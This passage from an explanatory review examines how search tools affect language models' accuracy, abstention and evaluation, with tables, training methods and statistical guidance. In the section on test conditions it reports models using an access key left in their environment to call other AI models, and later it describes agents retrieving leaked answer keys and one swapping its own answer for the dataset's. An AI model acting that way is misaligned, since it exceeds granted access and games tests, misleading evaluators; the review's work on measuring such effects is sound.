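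Simple changes to the prompt helped considerably. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised their abstention rate from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, and showing them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4 percent. In both cases, answer accuracy fell by less than two points and tokens per correctness fell by at least 20 percent. Adding ten documents per question stating that the question had no answer raised the abstention rate by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked these documents highly.

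With the better prompts, the models abstained more often than they had without search, when they averaged about 52 percent. The researchers did not test the same prompts without search, so it isn't clear whether search still did any harm. They conclude that models still cannot search rationally with these remedies. That seems fair, since even with examples the models tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

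### Search on everyday prompts

Amani and colleagues compared each model's answers with search on and off for the everyday prompts on which it had chosen to search. They also scored each model's answers to the prompts on which it had not searched. The table gives average scores out of 5.

| Model | Prompts | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 searched | 3.50 | 3.52 | 4.06 |
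| | Same 140, search disabled | 2.81 | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| | 860 not searched | 3.97 | 4.08 | 4.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 searched | 3.29 | 3.47 | 3.72 |
| | Same 825, search disabled | 3.41 | 3.30 | 3.85 |
| | 175 not searched | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.45 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 searched | 3.81 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| | Same 766, search disabled | 3.30 | 3.57 | 4.18 |
| | 234 not searched | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.61 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 searched | 3.13 | 3.50 | 3.74 |
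| | Same 584, search disabled | 2.50 | 2.91 | 3.48 |
| | 416 not searched | 3.85 | 4.07 | 4.26 |

Search improved ten of the twelve averages. The exceptions were factuality and relevance for Claude, which searched most often. GPT-5.3-chat searched least and gained most from each search.

All four models scored higher on the prompts they chose not to search for. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.97 for factuality on those prompts and 2.81 on the ones it had searched for. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when search is unnecessary. The models could evidently tell which prompts they would handle well from memory, but the researchers never ran the skipped prompts with search, so searching might have improved some of those answers too.

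These results are compatible with the lower abstention rates in *Over-Searching*. In both studies, search generally helped when there was something to find, and all nine models in *Over-Searching* answered more of the answerable questions correctly when they could search. The difference comes from the unanswerable half of the questions in *Over-Searching*, where a model gets credit only for abstaining. Amani and colleagues used ordinary prompts and did not score abstention separately. They also compared results with and without search only for prompts on which the model had chosen to search, while *Over-Searching* averaged over every question.

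A model may therefore be good at deciding when to look something up but bad at concluding afterward that there was nothing to find. Suppose the engineer asks whether a California appeals court has ruled on a seller with a very small stake, and none has. A search will still return rulings about sellers with larger stakes, and the model has to recognize that none of them answers her question.

### Continuing after the results stop helping

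Models often keep searching even when they rate the results as useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models questions that each required two facts, and allowed up to eight actions per question. In some runs, they made the search tool return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. After each result, they asked a copy of the model whether the result was useful, so that asking would not affect the original run.

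The models called the failed results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models kept searching on at least 93 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt. When they told the smaller models how many actions they had, the models tended to answer on the last one. With the limit doubled to 16, the models waited until the sixteenth action and used about twice as many calls, but didn't get more answers right. Telling models to answer after five useless results had at best a partial effect, and showing the smaller models a running count of those results didn't make them stop in response.

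The rule worked better when the harness enforced it. After the model had judged five results useless, the harness made it answer. Averaged over runs in which the tool worked and runs in which it failed in several different patterns, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 50.9 to 57.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 5, which already stopped partly in response to the evidence, gained 2.2 points, which could be chance.

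These gains depend on the scoring. The test scored missing and wrong answers the same, so a model lost nothing by guessing. Claude Haiku was still wrong on 60 percent of the questions it had to answer, and a lawyer would rather hear that the search had failed than get a guess. The rule also suits a tool that recovers quickly, as this one did after at most three failures. If a tool takes longer to recover, the rule can make the model give up just before a useful result arrives.

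A long search can also be reasonable if the model has no other way to answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues (*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, 2026) ran six open models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of documents in which people had marked the relevant ones. Between 77 and 94 percent of searches found no new relevant document, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a correct one.

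However, the models could hardly answer any of these questions from memory. On 366 questions where some models found a document containing the answer and others did not, those that found it were right 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for the others. A model that hadn't found the document had almost nothing to lose by continuing, so Liu and colleagues regard many of the long searches as a rational response to failure. They estimate that stopping every run after 20 searches would have lost 8 to 14 percent of the correct answers.

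Models also wasted searches after finding what they needed. Once a model had found a document containing the answer, 58 to 74 percent of its later searches added nothing new. As in the legal and multimedia tests described earlier, more searching was not associated with higher accuracy. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 74.1 percent of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0 percent correctly with a median of 33.

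### Training models to choose

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to search. The model attempts many questions, and training makes its successful behavior more common. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model learns to search almost every time, because searching often helps and is not penalized. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this within 50 training steps. By the end of training, about half of the model's searches came after it already had enough evidence.

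A fixed penalty for each search discourages necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones. When Tang and colleagues tried such a penalty, accuracy fell and training collapsed after about 250 steps.

The SAAS training method sets the penalty for searching according to what the model knows. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If it succeeds at least twice without search, every search on that question reduces its reward. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest that produced a correct answer. The penalties begin after the model has learned to use search well, and they apply only to correct answers, so the model can't benefit from a quick wrong guess.

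The table compares SAAS with two other training methods: Search-R1, which rewards correct answers, and HiPRAG, which also rewards useful steps. The figures are averages over seven sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Base model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No search | 23.1 | 0 |
| | Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 |
| | HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 |
| | SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 |
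| Qwen2.5-7B | No search | 29.1 | 0 |
| | Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| | HiPRAG | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| | SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 |

With the 3B model, SAAS was the most accurate method on average and used the fewest searches. With the 7B model, HiPRAG was on average 1.1 points more accurate than SAAS but searched more than twice as often. Its lead with the 7B model was larger on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, at 8.2 points. After SAAS training, the 7B model still searched on 45.9 percent of the questions it could have answered from memory.

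In *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model first reasons, as a separate step, about whether it can answer from memory, and then either answers or starts searching. During training, it learns to treat a question as answerable from memory if it had answered it correctly that way in at least half of its attempts.

AdaSearch made 34 to 38 percent fewer searches than Search-R1. Accuracy fell from 38.1 to 36.0 percent with Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.7 to 39.0 percent with Llama-3.2-3B. A fixed penalty for each search lowered accuracy further, to 33.2 and 36.2 percent. AdaSearch also lets a user read the model's reason for not searching, but that reason is often mistaken. When the Qwen version decided that it could answer from memory, it was right only 45 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell by only about two points because searching would not have corrected many of the wrong answers.

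Selective search can also increase how often a model searches. Wu and colleagues left their models unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, when the model needed help. On the descriptions from real chats, Mistral-Small-24B never searched on its own and scored 0.70. With the classifier controlling search, it searched on 73 percent of items and scored 0.79. For gpt-oss-120b, the search rate rose from 30 to 72 percent and the score from 0.72 to 0.76.

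The classifier worked less well with a calculator. It increased Mistral's use of the calculator on difficult arithmetic problems from 5 to 43 percent, and the score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The model may well have needed help with those problems, but it still had to write the right expression and use the result correctly. Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a tool would improve the answer. These were much less reliable, because the outcome depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

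## How should the effect of tool access be measured?

A fair test runs the model on the same questions with and without the tool, changes nothing else, and compares the two answers to each question. Most published tests in law and finance depart from this in some way, and many are too small. Reliably detecting a change of 0.02 on PRBench's scale would take about 1,225 tasks, but the whole benchmark has 1,100. Uneven grading and leaked answers can also make search look more useful than it is.

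### Offering a tool and using it

A law firm deciding whether to turn on search needs to know the effect of offering it. That is the average change over all the firm's questions, including those on which the model never searches. A developer who wants to know why some answers got worse needs the effect of using search, which is the change on the questions where the model did search. If the offer changes nothing when the model ignores it, then

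effect of the offer = share of questions searched × average effect where the model searched

In Amani and colleagues' test of everyday prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14 percent of prompts and gained 0.69 points of factuality on them, so offering search raised its overall score by about 0.14 × 0.69 = 0.10 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 82.5 percent and lost 0.12 points on them, so offering search lowered its overall score by about 0.10. Offering search changed the two overall scores by about the same amount in opposite directions, although using it had a much larger effect per prompt on GPT-5.3-chat.

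The assumption behind the formula can fail because tool descriptions and search instructions stay in the prompt even when the model doesn't search. It is safer to run every question with and without search available and directly measure the effect of offering it.

A common mistake is to compare a model's answers when it searched with its answers when it did not. GPT-5.3-chat searched on the prompts that were harder for it, so this comparison would make search appear to lower its score by 0.47 points.

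### Which conditions to run

To separate the effects of search and code, an evaluator needs four conditions: no tools, search only, code only, and both. Suppose a model scores 0.30 with no tools, 0.34 with search, 0.33 with code, and 0.34 with both. Code adds 0.03 by itself but nothing when the model also has search. Without the code-only condition, which PRBench lacked, the code interpreter would appear to have no effect.

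All four conditions should use the same harness, the same prompt apart from the tool descriptions, and the same limits on turns and time. A model without tools should also be able to work in steps, which it could not do in the tests by Drozdov and colleagues and Sugiura and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues concede that their comparison is not "a strict causal ablation" (a test that removes one component and changes nothing else), because their models wrote unequal numbers of drafts. The evaluator should choose the harness before seeing any scores, since reporting the best score from several harnesses inflates the result.

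The tool condition should contain only the tools under test. Sugiura and colleagues excluded early trials in which they had accidentally left an access key for other AI models in the test environment. One inheritance-tax question in those trials was also missing its image. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the key and had two Gemini models transcribe formulas and exam pages. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the key 59 times. It asked another model to solve the problem and to identify the past or practice exam the problem came from. Scores from those runs would have reflected help from other models as well as search and calculation.

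The no-tools condition matters even to someone who will only use the model with search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, tested models on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.8 percent, so they look about equally good at searching. But without tools, MiniMax solved 44.5 percent and DeepSeek only 20.4 percent, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

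If search lowers a model's scores, further conditions can help to find the cause.

| Condition | What the model gets | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle evidence | Exactly the evidence that experts marked as relevant | Whether the model fails to find and choose evidence or fails to reason from it |
| Specialist database | Court opinions or company filings instead of the open web | Whether poor web pages are the problem |
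| Blocked evidence | A working search tool, with every document that supports the correct answer removed | How much searching hurts when it cannot help |

*LiveBrowseComp* tested the blocked condition on six models with a fixed collection of documents. On average, the models solved 26.1 percent of the questions without tools and 6.2 percent when they searched the blocked collection. The paper concludes that the models use search mainly to confirm guesses and abandon correct ones when they find no support. That may be right, but a model that finds nothing also has a good reason not to guess, and a short-answer test would presumably mark an honest refusal as wrong. An evaluator who uses this condition should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

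### Sort the questions before the test

The average effect of search depends on the mix of questions. Suppose search raises a model's score by 10 points on questions that need an outside fact and lowers it by 4 points on the rest. If 30 percent of the questions need a fact, the average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = +0.2 points. If 60 percent do, it is +4.4 points. Two careful teams could therefore report quite different average effects for the same model because they chose different questions.

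Two experts should label each question before any model answers it. They would decide whether a competent specialist could answer from the prompt and general training, would need to look up a particular authority or figure, or could not answer because no answer exists. If they label the questions after seeing the results, they may be tempted to label every question as a lookup if search improved the models' answers to it.

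Many professional questions need both facts and reasoning, so it also helps to label each rubric criterion as one or the other. In the New Hampshire wiretapping task, naming *Glik v. Cunniffe* requires a fact that a search can supply, while arguing that the officer could not reasonably expect privacy in a public place requires reasoning. With search, a model might gain points on facts and lose as many on reasoning, which would leave its total score unchanged.

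An evaluator can also sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly without search, as the override rate does. The runs used for sorting must be separate from the baseline runs. Otherwise, chance can make search look more helpful than it is, as may have happened with PRBench's selection of hard questions.

### Compare the answers question by question

Suppose a model answers 250 legal tasks with and without search, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong.

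| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Wrong without search | 35 | 90 | 125 |
| Total | 135 | 115 | 250 |

Search raises the score from 50 to 54 percent, but a fifth of the answers that were right without search (25) are wrong with it. The averages would be the same if search had corrected ten answers and spoiled none, so a report that gives only averages doesn't show how many answers search made wrong.

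McNemar's test checks whether the gain could be chance. It ignores the 190 tasks on which the result stayed the same. If search made no difference overall, each of the other 60 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With b gains and c losses, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (35 − 25)² ÷ 60 = 1.67

The usual threshold is 3.84, a value that chance alone exceeds about one time in twenty. Chance alone produces 1.67 or more about one time in five, so it could explain this result. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. The result would have passed the threshold if at least 38 of the 60 changed answers had been gains.

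For rubric scores, which can take many values, the evaluator subtracts one score from the other on each task and works with the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models, and it works equally well for one model in two conditions. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two average scores and r is the correlation between the scores across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

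SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 r SE₁ SE₂)

The last term makes pairing worthwhile. A task that is hard without search is usually hard with it too, so r is positive and the standard error shrinks. In the example of 250 tasks, r is 0.52 and the margin of error is 6.1 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the margin would be 8.8 points, and they would need about twice as many tasks to reduce it to 6.1.

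Some of the 25 losses may not be caused by search, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The evaluator can check this by running the no-search condition twice. If 20 answers improve and 20 get worse between those two runs, most of the losses with search are probably due to ordinary variation between runs.

### How many tasks and how many runs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many tasks it needs. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores and δ is the smallest change worth detecting, the required number is

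n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change of size δ, at 80 percent. For a change of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25, n = 7.84 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.0004 = 1,225. The table also gives n for a standard deviation of 0.35.

| Change to detect | Tasks needed if s = 0.25 | Tasks needed if s = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
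| 0.05 | 196 | 385 |
| 0.04 | 307 | 601 |
| 0.03 | 545 | 1,068 |
| 0.02 | 1,225 | 2,401 |
| 0.01 | 4,900 | 9,604 |

Both standard deviations were assumed earlier for PRBench. Running 50 pilot tasks in both conditions would give a better estimate. With 250 tasks and the smaller standard deviation, the smallest change a test can reliably detect is about 0.044. Confirming GPT-5's gain of 0.006 on the PRBench law questions would take about 13,600 tasks.

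Repeated runs reduce the number of tasks required. Miller divides the variance of the differences into a part that comes from the tasks and a part that comes from random variation between runs:

s² = ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K

Here ω² is the variance of the tool's true effect across tasks, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances between runs in the two conditions, and K is the number of runs in each. Only the last two terms shrink as K increases. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing K from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

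Suppose that half of the variance of 0.0625 comes from random variation between runs. Running each task four times per condition would then reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a change of 0.02 from 1,225 to about 766. The model would have to write about 6,100 answers instead of 2,450, but this can still be worthwhile because computing is often cheaper than experts' time.

The evaluator should average the runs for each task and treat the task as one observation, because four runs of one task are less informative than four tasks. The evaluator should also account for related questions when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. The 321 questions in JFinBench come from 267 exam problems, so they are not fully independent.

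Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) to reduce the variation, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions. At the lowest temperature, a model might always answer correctly a true-or-false question it previously got right 60 percent of the time, and always answer incorrectly one it previously got right 40 percent of the time.

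Live search adds another source of variation. Chen (2026), who describes a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, points out that web pages change and that search companies don't disclose how they rank results. Agrawal and colleagues note that providers can change how a hosted model runs without changing its name. If an evaluator tests without search in March and with search in May, any of these changes could look like an effect of search. Alternating the two conditions over the same days avoids this. A fixed collection makes a test repeatable but doesn't show how well a commercial search product works, so an evaluator who wants to explain a result and also advise buyers may need to test with both a fixed collection and live search.

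### Grade both conditions by the same standard

A judge can favor answers written with search simply because it has more to check them against. Suppose the model's answers to the California engineer, with and without search, both include the true claim that an owner who sells her whole stake can promise not to compete. If the judge receives the pages that the model retrieved, it can confirm the claim in the search answer. It has no pages for the other answer, so it may treat the same claim as unsupported.

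Agrawal and colleagues dealt with this by assembling one package of evidence for each question from the company accounts and market data available at the time. The judge used the same package for both answers. A legal test could build its packages from the authorities that attorneys list for each question. If an answer cites a valid case outside the package, the judge should refer the answer to a person instead of marking it wrong.

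Scores are hard to compare when the grading standard changes between conditions, as it did in later tests by Agrawal and colleagues. On trading questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.41 with retrieved price data, graded against the common package, and 4.44 with ready-made indicators, graded against those indicators. Ready-made indicators are easier to use than raw prices, but the different grading standard may account for some of the two-point difference.

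The evaluator should also compare the judge with experts separately in each condition, because

measured effect = true effect + judge's bias with search − judge's bias without search

A grader's bias cancels out if it is the same with and without search. When Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's grading with that of attorneys, it wrongly passed 5.6 percent of criteria and wrongly failed 7.0 percent, so its scores were 1.4 points too low. Suppose it has this bias when grading answers written without search, but wrongly passes 9.6 percent and wrongly fails 3.0 percent when grading answers written with search, because citations make weak points look solid. It would still agree with the attorneys 87.4 percent of the time, but its scores for the answers written with search would be 6.6 points too high. Search would appear to add 8 points even if it had no effect on the quality of the answers.

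Existing checks are too limited to rule this out. Agrawal and colleagues had a person score 48 answers without knowing which model or condition produced them. The answers covered four comparisons, so each comparison had only about six pairs if they were evenly divided. Sugiura and colleagues regraded their models' answers with a second language model, and no overall score changed by more than 1.7 points. But they regraded only answers written without tools, and the two grading models may share a bias.

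Rubrics like PRBench's don't grade the connections between points, so they would need added criteria to test whether search breaks up an argument. A rubric for the engineer could include "Uses the sale of her whole stake to conclude that the exception probably covers her." Experts could also read the two answers in random order, with the links removed, and choose the one with the better argument.

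Evaluators should score citations separately from the rest of the answer. In Legal Research Bench, 4.3 percent of runs with tools met every criterion but failed because of a bad link or a link to the wrong authority. A model without tools has to produce its links from memory, so evaluators should report all-pass rates with and without the link check. They should also check whether the answer describes each source correctly and whether the source supports the claim, as in the study of Chinese legal reports.

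### When search finds the answer key

A model with search may find a copy of the test online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, measured how often three Perplexity search agents retrieved such a copy from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1 percent in a set of short factual questions, and 2 to 4 percent in a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset, and gave that instead.

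When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. Since only about 3 percent of questions were affected, the overall score would change by roughly half a point. But their detector flagged only Hugging Face addresses containing the test's name, so it missed copies on forums, blogs and other sites.

Leakage can be much more common on older exams. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of medical questions. It distinguished between finding pages that host the test, a question's text or source, and the question together with its answer. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answer for 24 percent of the medical entrance exam questions in MedMCQA, but for less than 1 percent of those in a newer set. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer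 for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set.

Search raised Tongyi's MedMCQA score from 72.5 to 87.3 percent. Its accuracy was about 97 percent when it found a leaked answer and 84 percent when it found only pages that host the test. If it would have answered 84 percent of the leaked questions correctly without the leak, leakage accounts for about three points of the 15-point gain. This estimate is rough because questions that lead a model to such pages may differ in difficulty from the rest. Tongyi scored 90 percent on questions for which it found no such pages, perhaps because it searched less on easy ones. Han and colleagues used a better method. They blocked the leaking site and reran the same questions.

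PRBench is exposed to this problem because Akyürek and colleagues published its tasks and rubrics on Hugging Face. A search that returns a rubric gives the model the points that earn credit and the mistakes to avoid. The 2025 search test probably took place before publication, so leakage probably doesn't explain its results, but anyone who repeats the test now should block every known copy. The private set of tasks that the researchers kept would be safer to use.

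Sugiura and colleagues instructed models not to use answer keys and had a language model audit the record of every attempt. In 8 of 11,556 attempts, a search result displayed the answer and the model's final answer matched it, though the model had not searched for an answer key in any of them. The researchers scored those attempts zero, which is strict, but there were too few to make a practical difference. The audit may have missed some cases, because the auditing model was given only the beginning and end of long tool returns.

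Warnings and access restrictions don't work well. Test designers often embed a canary string, a distinctive marker that helps developers keep the test out of training data. Han and colleagues found that people had uploaded copies without the marker and reposted tests that originally required permission to view. Date limits are also imperfect. A search filter relies on the dates recorded for web pages, which may be missing, and removes legitimate pages published after the cutoff. The instruction "Answer as of [date]" in Legal Research Bench specifies which law to apply, but it doesn't stop the search from returning newer material.

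Private questions offer better protection. Drozdov and colleagues released only five of their 413 questions. Even private questions can leak gradually, because each search sends part of a question to an outside company and published logs can reveal the rest.

Evaluators can also write new questions. The 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the researchers built the test, and every model answered fewer than 2 percent of them without tools. Such questions work well for measuring how much search can help, but they can't show whether it hurts, because a score that starts below 2 percent can hardly fall. The engineer's question wouldn't qualify for this kind of test, since it depends mostly on settled law.

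Leakage into training data has the opposite effect, making search look less useful because it raises the score without tools. Sugiura and colleagues used exams held after every reported training cutoff, but developers had reported no cutoff for nine of the twelve models.

### What a report should disclose

Tool logs let other researchers test explanations that scores can't settle. From such logs, the *LiveBrowseComp* researchers found that when a search returned evidence for the correct answer, four models used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time. A report on tool access should include:

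- the model versions, the dates of the runs, and the harness, with the reason for choosing it
- the full prompt in each condition, including tool descriptions, and the limits on turns, time, attempts and reasoning effort
- the search engine or document collection, and any blocked sites or date limits
- how the evaluators selected the questions, and how they decided which ones need outside facts
- the number of runs and the average score in every condition
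- the number of answers that improved and the number that got worse, with a paired margin of error
- results by question type and rubric category
- how often the model used each tool
- the number of empty answers, timeouts, refusals and failed tool calls, and how the evaluators scored them
- what evidence the judge saw, and how often it wrongly passed and wrongly failed criteria in each condition
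- the share of citations that exist, say what the answer claims, and support the point
- how the evaluators looked for leaked answers, how many they found, and what they did about them
- the cost and time per question in each condition, and the cost of each additional correct answer (in the example of 250 tasks, if search added $0.50 per task, the ten extra correct answers would cost $12.50 each)
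- the tool logs, with every query, address and tool return, or access for outside auditors if publishing the logs would reveal private questions
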